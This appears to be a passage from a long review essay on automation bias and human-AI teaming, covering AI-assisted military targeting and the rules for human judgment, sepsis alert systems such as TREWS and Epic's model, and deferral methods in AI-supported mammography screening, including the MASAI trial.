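In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn examined how common over-reliance is and who is most prone to it, which individual incidents can't show. In a survey experiment, they asked 9,000 adults in nine countries with AI industries of different sizes to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After giving a first answer, participants could receive advice from what the researchers described as either a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer. The descriptions also varied in how competent they made the adviser sound.

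People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect leveled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compared this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with limited skill overestimate their ability. Task difficulty, general trust in AI and the adviser's described competence also affected whether people changed their answers.

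A brief introduction to AI might therefore move some military staff from undertrust to overtrust. The experiment doesn't establish this, because it compared people who already differed in knowledge instead of teaching them. Its participants were also members of the public who risked nothing by being wrong. A trained analyst might check more carefully, or might be so used to correct advice that she checks less. Still, the result fits Hawley's view that crews need practice with a system's failures as well as training in how to operate it.

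### Does human approval give control?

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Mackiewicz (2026) argued in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* that binding procedures should require this, with human verification of lethal actions and an independent investigation of every AI-related failure. Defenders of human approval can cite the Chinese ship and the legal and moral value of making a person accountable for each strike.

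Critics reply that approval becomes a formality when targets arrive faster than people can examine them. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses made this case to Congress in September. Keating cited reporting by the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine that soldiers in Gaza often served as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system that identified suspected Hamas members, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10% of the time.

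A third group answers that people make deadly mistakes without AI too, so the fair comparison is with the old way of choosing targets. This is reasonable, and Minab may turn out to be such a mistake. But a lower error rate can still mean more errors if the team chooses more targets. Suppose that people working alone choose 200 targets and get 2% wrong, while a team with AI chooses 1,000 and gets 1% wrong. The error rate halves, but mistaken strikes rise from four to ten. Whether the extra strikes justify the additional mistakes depends on what the strikes achieve. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory.

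There is also little public evidence that AI has reduced the error rate. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined early US use of Maven in Somalia and found no sign that it had reduced civilian harm, which increased. Maven may not have caused the increase, since other parts of the campaign could also have changed.

*The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) argues that current forms of oversight can't work at machine speed and that governments should redesign them. Allies would agree in advance which judgments must stay with people, and would use AI to improve oversight. One judgment that might stay with people is whether a lawful strike is wise. In British practice, a policy adviser considers that question, while a legal adviser considers whether the strike would be lawful.

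A reviewer who sees only the software's summary will miss most of the errors in it, however senior she is. She can correct the software if she has a separate source of information, enough time to use it, and permission to delay the strike. Giving reviewers these three things seems more promising than adding another approval at the end.

### The US rule on human judgment

The main US rule is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon reissued in January 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each shot. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but the directive exempts some defenses that operators supervise. These include systems that protect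 bases from sudden or massed attacks, provided they select and engage only objects, such as incoming missiles, and not people.

The word "appropriate" lets the Pentagon require more human involvement for a drone hunting vehicles than for a battery facing a missile attack. It could also allow the problem Hawley saw in air defense, where an older requirement for "positive human control" had no clear definition, so officials could say they met it by having someone sit at the console.

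Because Maven recommends targets and does not fire, the directive's design requirements don't directly cover it. Humans approve its targets under the military's ordinary targeting procedures. In March, the Pentagon made Maven a program of record, which gives it long-term status and is meant to secure its funding. Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, objected that when a strike causes grave civilian harm, no rule requires the military to pause, submit to an independent audit and account publicly for what happened. Such a rule would not depend on a reviewer noticing the error in time, but it would take effect only after people had died.

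## Hospital sepsis alerts and treatment advice

Unlike the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, a doctor who gets a computer alert about a patient can usually check at the bedside, but every check takes time from other patients. Many hospitals use such alerts for sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Sepsis kills an estimated 250,000 people a year in the United States, according to epocrates' *FDA clears first AI tool to flag sepsis before clinicians can* (2026).

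Doctors treat sepsis with antibiotics and fluids, and delaying treatment raises the risk of death. CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* reports that survival falls by up to 8% for each hour of delay. In 2017, Seymour and colleagues found a smaller effect in New York hospitals, where the odds of dying rose by about 4% per hour. But early signs such as fever and a fast heartbeat are common in other illnesses, so an alarm sensitive enough to catch sepsis early will also flag many patients who don't have it. Needless antibiotics can cause side effects and breed resistant bacteria, and large volumes of fluid can harm people with heart failure.

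### Why most sepsis alerts are false

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, is a fairly accurate alarm. Over two years at five hospitals, it flagged 82% of sepsis cases, as Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, reported. It also flagged about 5% of the visits without sepsis. About 21 visits in every 1,000 involved sepsis, which gives these results per 1,000 visits:

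| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 17 | 50 | 67 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 929 | 933 |

Most of the alerts are false, as with alarms for rare machine faults. Only 17 of the 67 (25%) are correct. In a unit where 10% of patients had sepsis, 64% of the same alarm's alerts would be correct.

An alert that is right 25% of the time raises the probability of sepsis from 2% to 25%. A doctor with calibrated trust would treat it as a reason to examine the patient and not as a diagnosis. But there is a 24% chance that the first five alerts a doctor sees are all false. Many false alerts can lead to alarm fatigue, in which clinicians respond less to all alarms. Like the simulated drone operators who abandoned their aid, a doctor who stops checking alerts may never learn which were right.

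### What TREWS does and what clinicians do

The developers trained TREWS on five years of records from three hospitals. The software continually estimates each patient's risk of sepsis from vital signs, laboratory results, notes and medical history. When the risk is high enough, it shows an icon in the electronic patient record rather than a pop-up that would interrupt other work.

Clicking the icon opens a page that lists the measurements used to estimate the patient's risk, with stars beside the most important ones. The software chooses which measurements to star by replacing each value with the population average and calculating how much the estimate changes. The doctor then confirms that the patient has sepsis, dismisses the alert, or pauses it until more information is available. A nurse can screen the patient first and pass the alert on, but only doctors and other qualified staff can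 order treatment from the page.

In the four-stage scheme of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, the software acquires and analyzes information for every patient, while people decide and act. Clinicians wanted to be able to verify an alert at the bedside, so the developers made TREWS wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting them, giving up some warning time to gain their trust.

Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of the 31,591 alerts, and for 73% within three hours. Henry and colleagues noted that users of most such systems respond to only 6% to 45% of alerts. Doctors confirmed 38% of the alerts they evaluated. They confirmed 71% of the alerts that a later computer analysis of the records classed as correct and about 25% of those it classed as false, so they were not simply accepting whatever the software flagged. The comparison is imperfect because the later analysis can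 also misclassify patients.

Doctors more often dismissed a correct alert when the patient lacked typical symptoms or was severely ill, and during evening and night shifts. An alert is most useful when the doctor would otherwise miss the case, but doctors may be least likely to believe it in those cases.

### Prompt confirmation and survival

In 2022, Roy Adams and colleagues published the main study of patient outcomes. TREWS monitored 590,736 patients at the five hospitals, and the analysis focused on 6,877 with sepsis whom it had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for differences between patients, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, a research review, called this rare prospective evidence that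 an alert can improve outcomes.

Clinicians' own judgments and workloads determined which alerts they confirmed promptly, so the study was not a randomized test. In a hypothetical hospital where prompt confirmation has no effect, half of the patients are straightforward cases, of whom 10% die, and half are complicated, of whom 25% die. If clinicians promptly confirm alerts for 80% of the straightforward cases and 50% of the complicated ones, mortality will be 15.8% with prompt confirmation and 20.7% without it. This gap of almost five points comes entirely from which patients are in each group.

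Adams and colleagues adjusted for recorded differences such as severity of illness. This would remove this gap if the records captured everything that made a case complicated, but the analysis could not adjust for what doctors saw at the bedside and did not record. Comparing prompt with late confirmation also does not measure the effect of installing TREWS, because every patient in the analysis had an alert.

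Randomly assigning wards to have an alert or not avoids both problems. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a randomized trial in Thailand in which 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour with a machine-learning alert, compared with about 60% under usual care. In Saudi Arabia, Arabi and colleagues (2024) introduced a simple rule-based alert in 45 wards in random order, and in-hospital deaths within 90 days fell by about 15% in relative terms. A pooled analysis of 18 studies in *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* linked alerts to a 19% lower risk of death. These results make it more plausible that TREWS helps, but they don't show how much.

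### How clinicians came to rely on TREWS

Henry and colleagues interviewed 13 doctors and 7 nurses at one of the hospitals. Nobody fully understood the model, and some wrongly thought it only checked whether measurements exceeded fixed limits, as the hospital's previous alert had done. The clinicians didn't think understanding its reasoning in a particular case would change their decisions, and they had little time to explore features such as the stars.

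The clinicians came to trust TREWS by watching how it behaved with different patients, hearing colleagues recommend it, and learning how researchers had tested it. They also valued the chance to question its developers and request changes. One clinician compared using the tool to "applying the judgment of the creators of that tool". In Lee and See's terms, their trust was based much more on performance and purpose than on process.

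TREWS compared well with the previous alert, which one doctor called "irritating" because it kept recommending a repeat blood test even after the doctor had ruled out sepsis. Clinicians described TREWS as a "second pair of eyes" and made the final decision themselves, though some worried that colleagues would stop assessing patients and defer to the tool. Clinicians suggested that trial evidence, or seeing patients develop sepsis after someone had dismissed an alert, could persuade them to act on alerts before symptoms appeared.

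The interviews record why clinicians thought they trusted TREWS, and the actual reasons may differ. All 20 clinicians had used the system for at least six months and had agreed to be interviewed, so they may have viewed it more favorably than their colleagues did. Several of the researchers also had a stake in the results. Suchi Saria, the senior researcher, founded Bayesian Health, the company that sells TREWS.

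### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic patient records, released its own sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021, Andrew Wong's team published an independent test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model flagged 18% of the stays but caught only 33% of the sepsis cases. Of the flagged patients, 12% had sepsis, so doctors would have had to check about eight to find one case, twice as many as with TREWS.

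The first version also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who has ordered antibiotics probably suspects an infection already, so she learns little from an alert based on the order. The commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the model's accuracy fell from 87% to 63% on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% on data from before they ordered a blood culture. Staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023.

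The commentary attributes much of TREWS's better record to involving nurses and doctors in its design. That is plausible given the interviews, but the two systems also differed in their data, their definitions of sepsis and the support they got from hospitals. TREWS was also more accurate, which by itself would lead clinicians to check more of its alerts.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital can adjust using its own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. They set the alarm at each site to catch 60% of sepsis cases. The new version outperformed the old one at every site, and 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old version.

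Two of the sites show how much depends on how common sepsis is:

| | MetroHealth, Cleveland | Oregon Health & Science University |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 1.8% | 6.4% |
| False alerts among patients without sepsis | 4% | 12% |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 20% | 26% |

In Oregon, the alarm was three times as likely to flag a patient without sepsis, yet a doctor there had more reason to believe an alert. The score threshold that caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across the four systems, so a doctor who changes hospitals can't assume that a score means the same thing at both.

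When the new model was right, its first alert typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the doctor's first relevant order, such as a blood culture or an antibiotic. This leaves time to act, but staff would still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduced the number of alerts without making them more accurate. The published accuracy may be somewhat too high because clinicians saw the alerts during the study, and an alert could prompt the cultures and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis.

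As of August 2025, 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals used the new version, while more than 100 organizations still used the original.

TREWS also has a commercial successor, Bayesian Health's Sepsis Flagging Device, which the US medical-device regulator, the FDA (2026), cleared in April 2026. The device analyzes 115 items from the patient record and displays "Sepsis Risk High". It can flag patients before anyone suspects sepsis, whereas the earlier device that the FDA used for comparison makes a single prediction after a doctor has ordered a blood culture. The FDA's terms prohibit using the flag as the sole basis for a diagnosis. In September, Bayesian Health (2026) announced that Medicare had approved an extra payment for the device, which gives hospitals a financial reason to adopt it.

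### Learning doses from past records

Software can also recommend treatment after a diagnosis. The best-known example is the "AI Clinician", which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues presented in 2018. It recommends doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Doctors disagree about how to balance the two, since too little of either can starve the organs of blood and too much can damage them.

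Reinforcement learning normally works by trial and error, which would be unacceptable with these patients. The researchers instead learned a policy from 17,083 past intensive-care stays:

1. They divided each patient's treatment into four-hour blocks and described the patient's condition in each block with 48 measurements.
2. They grouped similar conditions into 750 states.
3. They sorted treatments into 25 actions, combining five levels of fluid with five levels of vasopressor.
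4. They counted how often each action led from one state to another.
5. They assigned 100 points for survival and −100 for death, and calculated which action in each state had the highest expected total.

On average, the resulting policy recommended more vasopressors and less fluid than doctors had given. In records from other hospitals, mortality was lowest among patients whose doses were close to the recommended ones.

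That result has the same weakness as the comparison of prompt and late TREWS confirmations. Doctors may match the policy most often with patients who are easy to treat and would have survived anyway. The 48 measurements don't include everything a doctor notices at the bedside, so two patients the software puts in the same state may have received different doses for good reasons.

Patients whose treatment followed the policy throughout are also hard to find. If doctors chose the recommended action half the time, independently in each block, only one patient in 262,144 would match the policy in all 18 blocks of a three-day treatment. We would expect none among 17,083 patients. Statisticians can give more weight to patients whose treatment was likely under the policy, but then a few patients may determine the result. Gottesman and colleagues warned of this problem in their 2019 guidelines for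 reinforcement learning in healthcare.

Researchers can at least check the policy for obvious dangers. In 2022, Paul Festor, Komorowski and colleagues defined four hazardous situations and found that the AI Clinician made fewer dangerous choices than doctors in three of them. They then changed the reward to penalize such choices and trained a safer version. This check can find only hazards that researchers have defined.

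### Unsafe doses in a simulated ward

If the policy can't be fully tested in advance, patients depend on doctors to reject bad advice. Festor and colleagues (2025) tested whether 38 intensive-care doctors would do so in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a patient chart, and an experimenter playing the nurse. The doctors chose doses, saw a safe or unsafe recommendation, and could then revise their choice.

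The doctors distinguished well between safe and unsafe recommendations, rejecting 92% of the unsafe ones and 29% of the safe ones. But they had committed to a dose before they saw the advice, which gave them something to compare it with. A busy doctor who sees the recommendation first might be easier to mislead. A slightly wrong dose would also be harder to spot than a plainly unsafe one.

Explanations did not seem to help the doctors. Eye-tracking glasses showed that they looked more at a recommendation when it was unsafe, but they didn't look more at its explanation or check the chart or monitor more often.

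In a related experiment by Nagendran and colleagues (2023), 86 intensive-care doctors prescribed doses for patients shown on a screen. The software's recommendations strongly influenced their prescriptions, but adding an explanation of which measurements mattered made no further difference. Doctors' ratings of the explanations' usefulness were unrelated to whether the explanations had changed their prescriptions, so such ratings are a poor way to test an explanation.

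Explanations also failed to protect doctors from bad diagnostic advice. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* cites a randomized experiment in which clinicians made diagnoses with a deliberately biased model. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) ran such an experiment with 457 clinicians, whose accuracy was 73% without advice. The biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without an explanation and by 9.1 points with one. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, explanations can increase trust in wrong recommendations.

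### When language models give doctors wrong advice

Language models can advise on almost any case and justify their advice in fluent prose, but good advice doesn't guarantee better decisions. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76%, and those with only their usual resources scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had it missed most of its potential benefit. They may have trusted it too little or asked it the wrong questions.

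Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested the opposite danger in a randomized trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult or ignore advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. One group received correct advice on every case, while the other received advice with deliberate errors on three. Average scores were 84.9% with correct advice and 73.3% with partly flawed advice, a difference of 14 points after adjustment.

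If the whole difference came from the three flawed cases, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower. A model that made such errors in one case out of 20 would lower the average by only 1.4 points. The trial also had no group without advice, so it can't separate the harm done by wrong advice from the loss of correct advice. Jabbour and colleagues' experiment could separate them because it measured accuracy without advice, and it found that wrong advice did harm. Newer language models make fewer errors than GPT-4o, but doctors who seldom see an error may be less prepared to catch one.

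All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate a model's answers critically. The training did not eliminate overreliance, and the trial could not test whether it reduced overreliance because there were no untrained doctors for comparison. In another trial by Qazi's group, doctors with GPT-4o scored 71.4% and doctors without it scored 42.6%. Trained doctors can therefore benefit greatly from a language model, but both groups had received the training, so this trial also could not measure how much the training contributed.

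Clinical experience may offer some protection against automation bias. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with 20 radiology residents, the odds of this bias were less than a tenth as high among the more senior residents as among their juniors. With so few residents, the true difference could be much smaller. The researchers randomized the advice but could not randomize seniority, so something other than experience may explain the difference.

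*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) came closer to practice by testing a voice-based assistant that made suggestions while doctors were still questioning a simulated patient. This randomized study also found a sign of overreliance. Advice given this early may steer a doctor's questions, and she may then never collect the evidence that would show the advice was wrong.

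One proposed remedy is for doctors to make their own assessment first and to practice with deliberately wrong recommendations, much as Hawley wanted Patriot crews to practice with the system's failures. To test this training, researchers would have to assign it at random, give every doctor the same mix of good and bad advice, and count how often doctors rejected the good advice. They would need that count because training that only made doctors more suspicious would replace overtrust with undertrust.

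## Mammography: deciding which scans the machine reads and which a person reads

In breast screening, software can determine how many people look at a mammogram (an X-ray image of the breast), or whether anyone does, whereas a sepsis alert leaves the decision to a clinician. Nearly all of these scans are normal. Swedish radiologists find about five cancers for every 1,000 women they screen.

European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists examine every scan, but several countries have too few experienced breast radiologists to sustain it, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*. In the Danish screening described in *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, neither reader sees the other's verdict. If they disagree, a third radiologist sees both verdicts and decides whether to recall the woman for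 more tests. In the UK, the second reader can see the first reader's opinion, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the verdict is right. Most US clinics use one reader.

### Places for the machine

Software can replace the second reader, join two radiologists as a third, sort scans into those for one reader and those for two (triage), or decide some scans alone. The Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD compared several of these arrangements on the same women. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a meta-analysis, lists its results:

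| Who reads the scan | Cancers found per 1,000 women | Women recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4.50 | 2.93% |
| One radiologist and the software | 4.70 | 2.80% |
| Two radiologists and the software | 4.84 | 3.10% |
| Software alone | 4.43 | 1.55% |

Replacing one radiologist with software halved the radiologists' reading without reducing the number of cancers detected. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the arrangement in the last row of the table still involved people, because scans above a set risk score went to a conference of radiologists.

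Each of these arrangements treats every scan alike. A machine that sends only some scans to a person needs a rule for choosing them.

### Learning to defer

The simplest rule is for the machine to decide when it is confident and pass the other scans to a person. Computer scientists call this rejection learning. Each scan passed to a person carries a fixed penalty *c*, and the machine decides whenever its chance of error is below *c*.

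Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, objected that this rule ignores who receives the case. If a machine is poor at recognizing melanomas without pigment but the doctor is worse, the machine should decide even when its confidence is low. The paper proposed "learning to defer", which trains the machine on the errors of the whole team.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, wrote the loss for one case in a form equivalent to this:

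loss = (1 − *r*) × (1 if the machine is wrong, 0 if right) + *r* × (1 if the person is wrong, 0 if right)

Here *r* is 1 if the machine defers and 0 if it decides. The average loss is the team's error rate. To minimize it, the machine should defer whenever the person is at least as likely as the machine to be right on that kind of case.

In this invented example, half of the scans are clear and half show dense tissue:

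| Kind of scan | Machine is right | Person is right |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 95% | 99% |
| Dense | 60% | 50% |

If the machine decides only when it is at least 90% confident, it will keep the clear scans and pass the dense ones to a person. The team will then be right 72.5% of the time, which is worse than the machine alone (77.5%) or the person alone (74.5%). Although the machine reads clear scans accurately, the person reads them even more accurately, so the best policy is to give the clear scans to the person and the dense ones to the machine. The team is then right 79.5% of the time.

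This ignores the person's time. Mozannar and Sontag allow an extra penalty each time the machine defers to a person, and in the example, if that penalty were above 0.04, it would be better for the machine to read the clear scans too. Screening programs adopt software partly because radiologists are scarce, so the size of the penalty could matter as much as the accuracy of the machine or the radiologist.

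A computer can't easily minimize the error rate directly. Mozannar and Sontag therefore treat "defer" as one more possible answer, beside "cancer" and "no cancer", and have the machine give each answer a probability. They train it with a smoother loss:

loss = −log(probability of the correct answer) − log(probability of "defer")

The second term counts only when the person was right, so training raises the probability of "defer" on the kinds of cases the person tends to get right. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the machine assigns a probability of about 50% to "defer" and 48% to the more likely diagnosis on the clear scans above, so it defers. On the dense scans, it assigns 33% to "defer" and 40% to the more likely diagnosis, so it makes the diagnosis itself.

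Training a machine to diagnose and to defer at the same time also lets a simple model concentrate on the cases that the person finds hard. But according to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), training with the loss used for this, or with its early extensions, is not guaranteed to find a perfect division of labor even if the model is capable of one.

Most of the early evidence came from simulated people. Madras and colleagues simulated decision-makers who were accurate, biased or inconsistent, and Mozannar and Sontag used synthetic experts for chest X-rays.

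### CoDoC

A hospital usually can't retrain the diagnostic software it buys. CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), which Google researchers published in its final form in 2023, adds a small second model and leaves the diagnostic software unchanged. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, trained it on three facts about each past case: the software's confidence score, the clinicians' verdict, and whether the patient turned out to have the disease. It works as follows:

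1. For each level of confidence, CoDoC estimates how often the clinicians and the software were right, separately for patients with and without the disease.
2. It weighs missed disease against false alarms, using a setting that the designers choose.
3. It finds the range of scores in which the clinicians do better, and defers new cases that fall in that range.

CoDoC smooths its estimates across neighboring scores because a screening dataset contains few cancers, and a rule fitted to so few cases may fail on new patients.

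Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on past scans from 25,856 women in England, of whom 414 had a confirmed cancer within 39 months. Sensitivity is the share of cancers caught, and specificity is the share of women without cancer who are correctly identified as cancer-free.

| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| Software alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
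| CoDoC, set to reduce false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC, set to catch more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |

In both CoDoC rows, deferred scans went to ordinary double reading. The first setting cut human readings per scan from 2.1 to 0.7. The researchers reported 25% fewer false positives, although the specificities in the table imply about 20% fewer. The second setting would catch about 14 more cancers than double reading but also produce about 250 more false alarms. The researchers counted its specificity as no worse than that of double reading because they allowed a margin of five percentage points.

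CoDoC can't help when either the AI or the clinician is better across nearly all cases. The researchers also tested it with five commercial programs that check chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis, and it improved results for only three. For the other two, it gained almost nothing even when the researchers gave it an unfair advantage by training the deferral rule on the test cases.

Google DeepMind (2023) described the tests as "hypothetical medical settings". The tests used past verdicts from radiologists who had read every scan. Radiologists who receive only the scans the machine defers to them may read those scans differently, and only a trial with working radiologists can measure any difference.

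### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested triage with working radiologists. From April 2021 to December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading at four sites in southwest Sweden.

The software, Transpara, gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the software also marked suspicious spots on scans scored 8 or higher.

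Transpara's makers set the scale so that each score covers roughly a tenth of scans, according to *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness*. The rule should then require about 1.1 readings per scan instead of 2, or 45% fewer. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports an actual reduction of 44.2%.

The researchers had worried that single reading would miss cancers, so they set a minimum safe detection rate of more than three cancers per 1,000 women, according to Healthcare in Europe. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that an interim analysis of 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. The difference was significant in the full trial.

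Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) then reported on interval cancers in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. These are cancers that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of a woman's last one.

| Result | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
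| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The 12% reduction in interval cancers that Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) credited to AI could be due to chance, because the trial's 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers set out to show that AI-supported reading was no more than 20% worse, and it narrowly passed that test. The AI-supported group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89) and fewer large ones (38 compared with 48).

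If the extra cancers found at screening had all been ones that would otherwise have appeared before the next screening, interval cancers would have fallen by about 1.4 per 1,000. They fell by 0.2, and even a 35% reduction would be only 0.6. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably have stayed hidden until the next round or longer, and some might never have harmed the woman, which would make them overdiagnoses. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper, argues against overdiagnosis as the explanation because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Invasiveness supports this argument, but small size is also consistent with overdiagnosis. Results from later screening rounds would be better evidence.

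The trial also tested triage and detection support together. Removing a reader is unlikely by itself to increase the number of cancers found, so the scores and marks probably helped readers find more cancers, and triage probably reduced their work.

### Routine use in Germany

Radiologists may be more careful than usual during a trial, so evidence from everyday screening is useful. In 2025 Nora Eisemann and colleagues published PRAIM, a study of 463,094 women at 12 German screening sites. The software labeled some scans as normal. It also alerted the radiologist if they had called a scan normal that it rated highly suspicious. With the software, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled about the same share of women.

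The radiologists chose whether to use the software, so the two groups of scans may have differed in ways that statistical adjustment couldn't correct. Still, there was also a gain in MASAI, which used different software in another country. The European position paper also cites a non-randomized study in which detection rose by 17% while the reading workload fell by 34%.

### Asking for help according to trust

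MASAI's triage rule used only the software's score, so the number of readers a scan got did not depend on who was on duty or how tired they were. Three studies from 2025, none on mammograms, tested rules that take more into account.

Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, built a closed loop in which a person's responses change when the machine requests help. Sixteen engineers and scientists worked with software that labeled pictures of objects such as ships and birds. The software labeled 80% of the pictures correctly and indicated whether it needed help with each one.

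In the first round, the software prompted the person for help when its confidence was below 50%. This threshold fell by five points when she ignored a prompt and rose by five when she stepped in without one. In the second round, one neural network predicted her trust from the software's accuracy, its confidence and her past responses. Another used the predicted trust and the software's confidence to predict whether she would help, and that prediction determined whether the software prompted her.

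Each participant worked with two versions of the software. One took the probability it gave its chosen label as its confidence, which is often misleadingly high. The other had an extra network trained to predict whether the label was correct. In the first round, the better self-assessment gave these results over 50 pictures:

| Result | Ordinary confidence | Trained self-assessment |
|---|---|---|
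| Software errors the person let through | 4.75 | 2.37 |
| Unnecessary takeovers by the person | 9.37 | 4.1 |
| Team accuracy | 90% | 95% |

Reported trust was also about 34% higher, and the second round had similar results. But both versions used the closed loop, so the experiment shows that accurate confidence is useful, not that predicting trust is. The loop could also make overtrust worse, because a person who wrongly ignores requests lowers the threshold, and the software then asks her less often. The software in the second round also predicted whether she would help, although the team's score depends on whether she should help.

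### Referral that depends on workload

A person given too many cases will do worse on all of them. *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan, 2025) gives each case a referral index, which is the expected loss if the machine decides minus the expected loss if the person does. The person's expected loss depends on how many cases she gets. For each possible workload, the machine therefore picks the cases with the highest indices and adds those indices up. It then chooses the workload with the largest total.

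Suppose the machine's chances of error on three scans are 30%, 20% and 12%. The radiologist's chance of error is 5% per scan if she reads one, 8% if she reads two and 15% if she reads all three. Referring the most doubtful scan to her prevents 0.25 errors on average, referring the two most doubtful prevents 0.34, and referring all three prevents only 0.17. The third scan should therefore stay with the machine, even though she would read it more accurately if it were her only one.

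Kaza and colleagues tested the method on a simulated radar screen, where people had two minutes to classify objects as hostile or not. They first measured how often 18 people made mistakes at different workloads, then had 14 others work under two referral policies. One policy used the index, and the other referred seven random objects from each batch of 30. Costs were significantly lower with the index.

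Random referral is a weak baseline, and its workload of seven also came from measurements of the first group. The experiment therefore shows that choosing the right cases helps, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of adjusting for workload. In the researchers' simulations, a policy that chose cases well but kept the workload constant did almost as well as the full method. This would help a screening clinic, because a constant workload would be easier to schedule.

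### Learning whom to follow

Both methods need data on the person in advance. Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, proposed a method that learns during the work instead. A contextual bandit is a simple form of reinforcement learning. It uses the facts of a case to choose an option, then receives a reward, but its choice doesn't affect the next case.

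Here the facts include the person's opinion and the machine's. The bandit estimates the best answer, then marks each opinion as one to trust or not, depending on whether it matches. Henrique and Santos measured success by "trust calibration distance":

distance = total reward if every decision had been the best one − total reward actually earned

They tested the idea on records from an earlier experiment in which 21 doctors diagnosed growths in colonoscopy videos, before and after seeing an AI's opinion. A correct diagnosis earned a point and a wrong one lost a point. Over 8,619 diagnoses, the rewards convert to these accuracies:

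| Who decides | Distance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 3,390 | 80% |
| AI alone | 2,316 | 87% |
| Doctors after seeing the AI's opinion | 2,640 | 85% |
| Best of three bandits | 761 | 96% |

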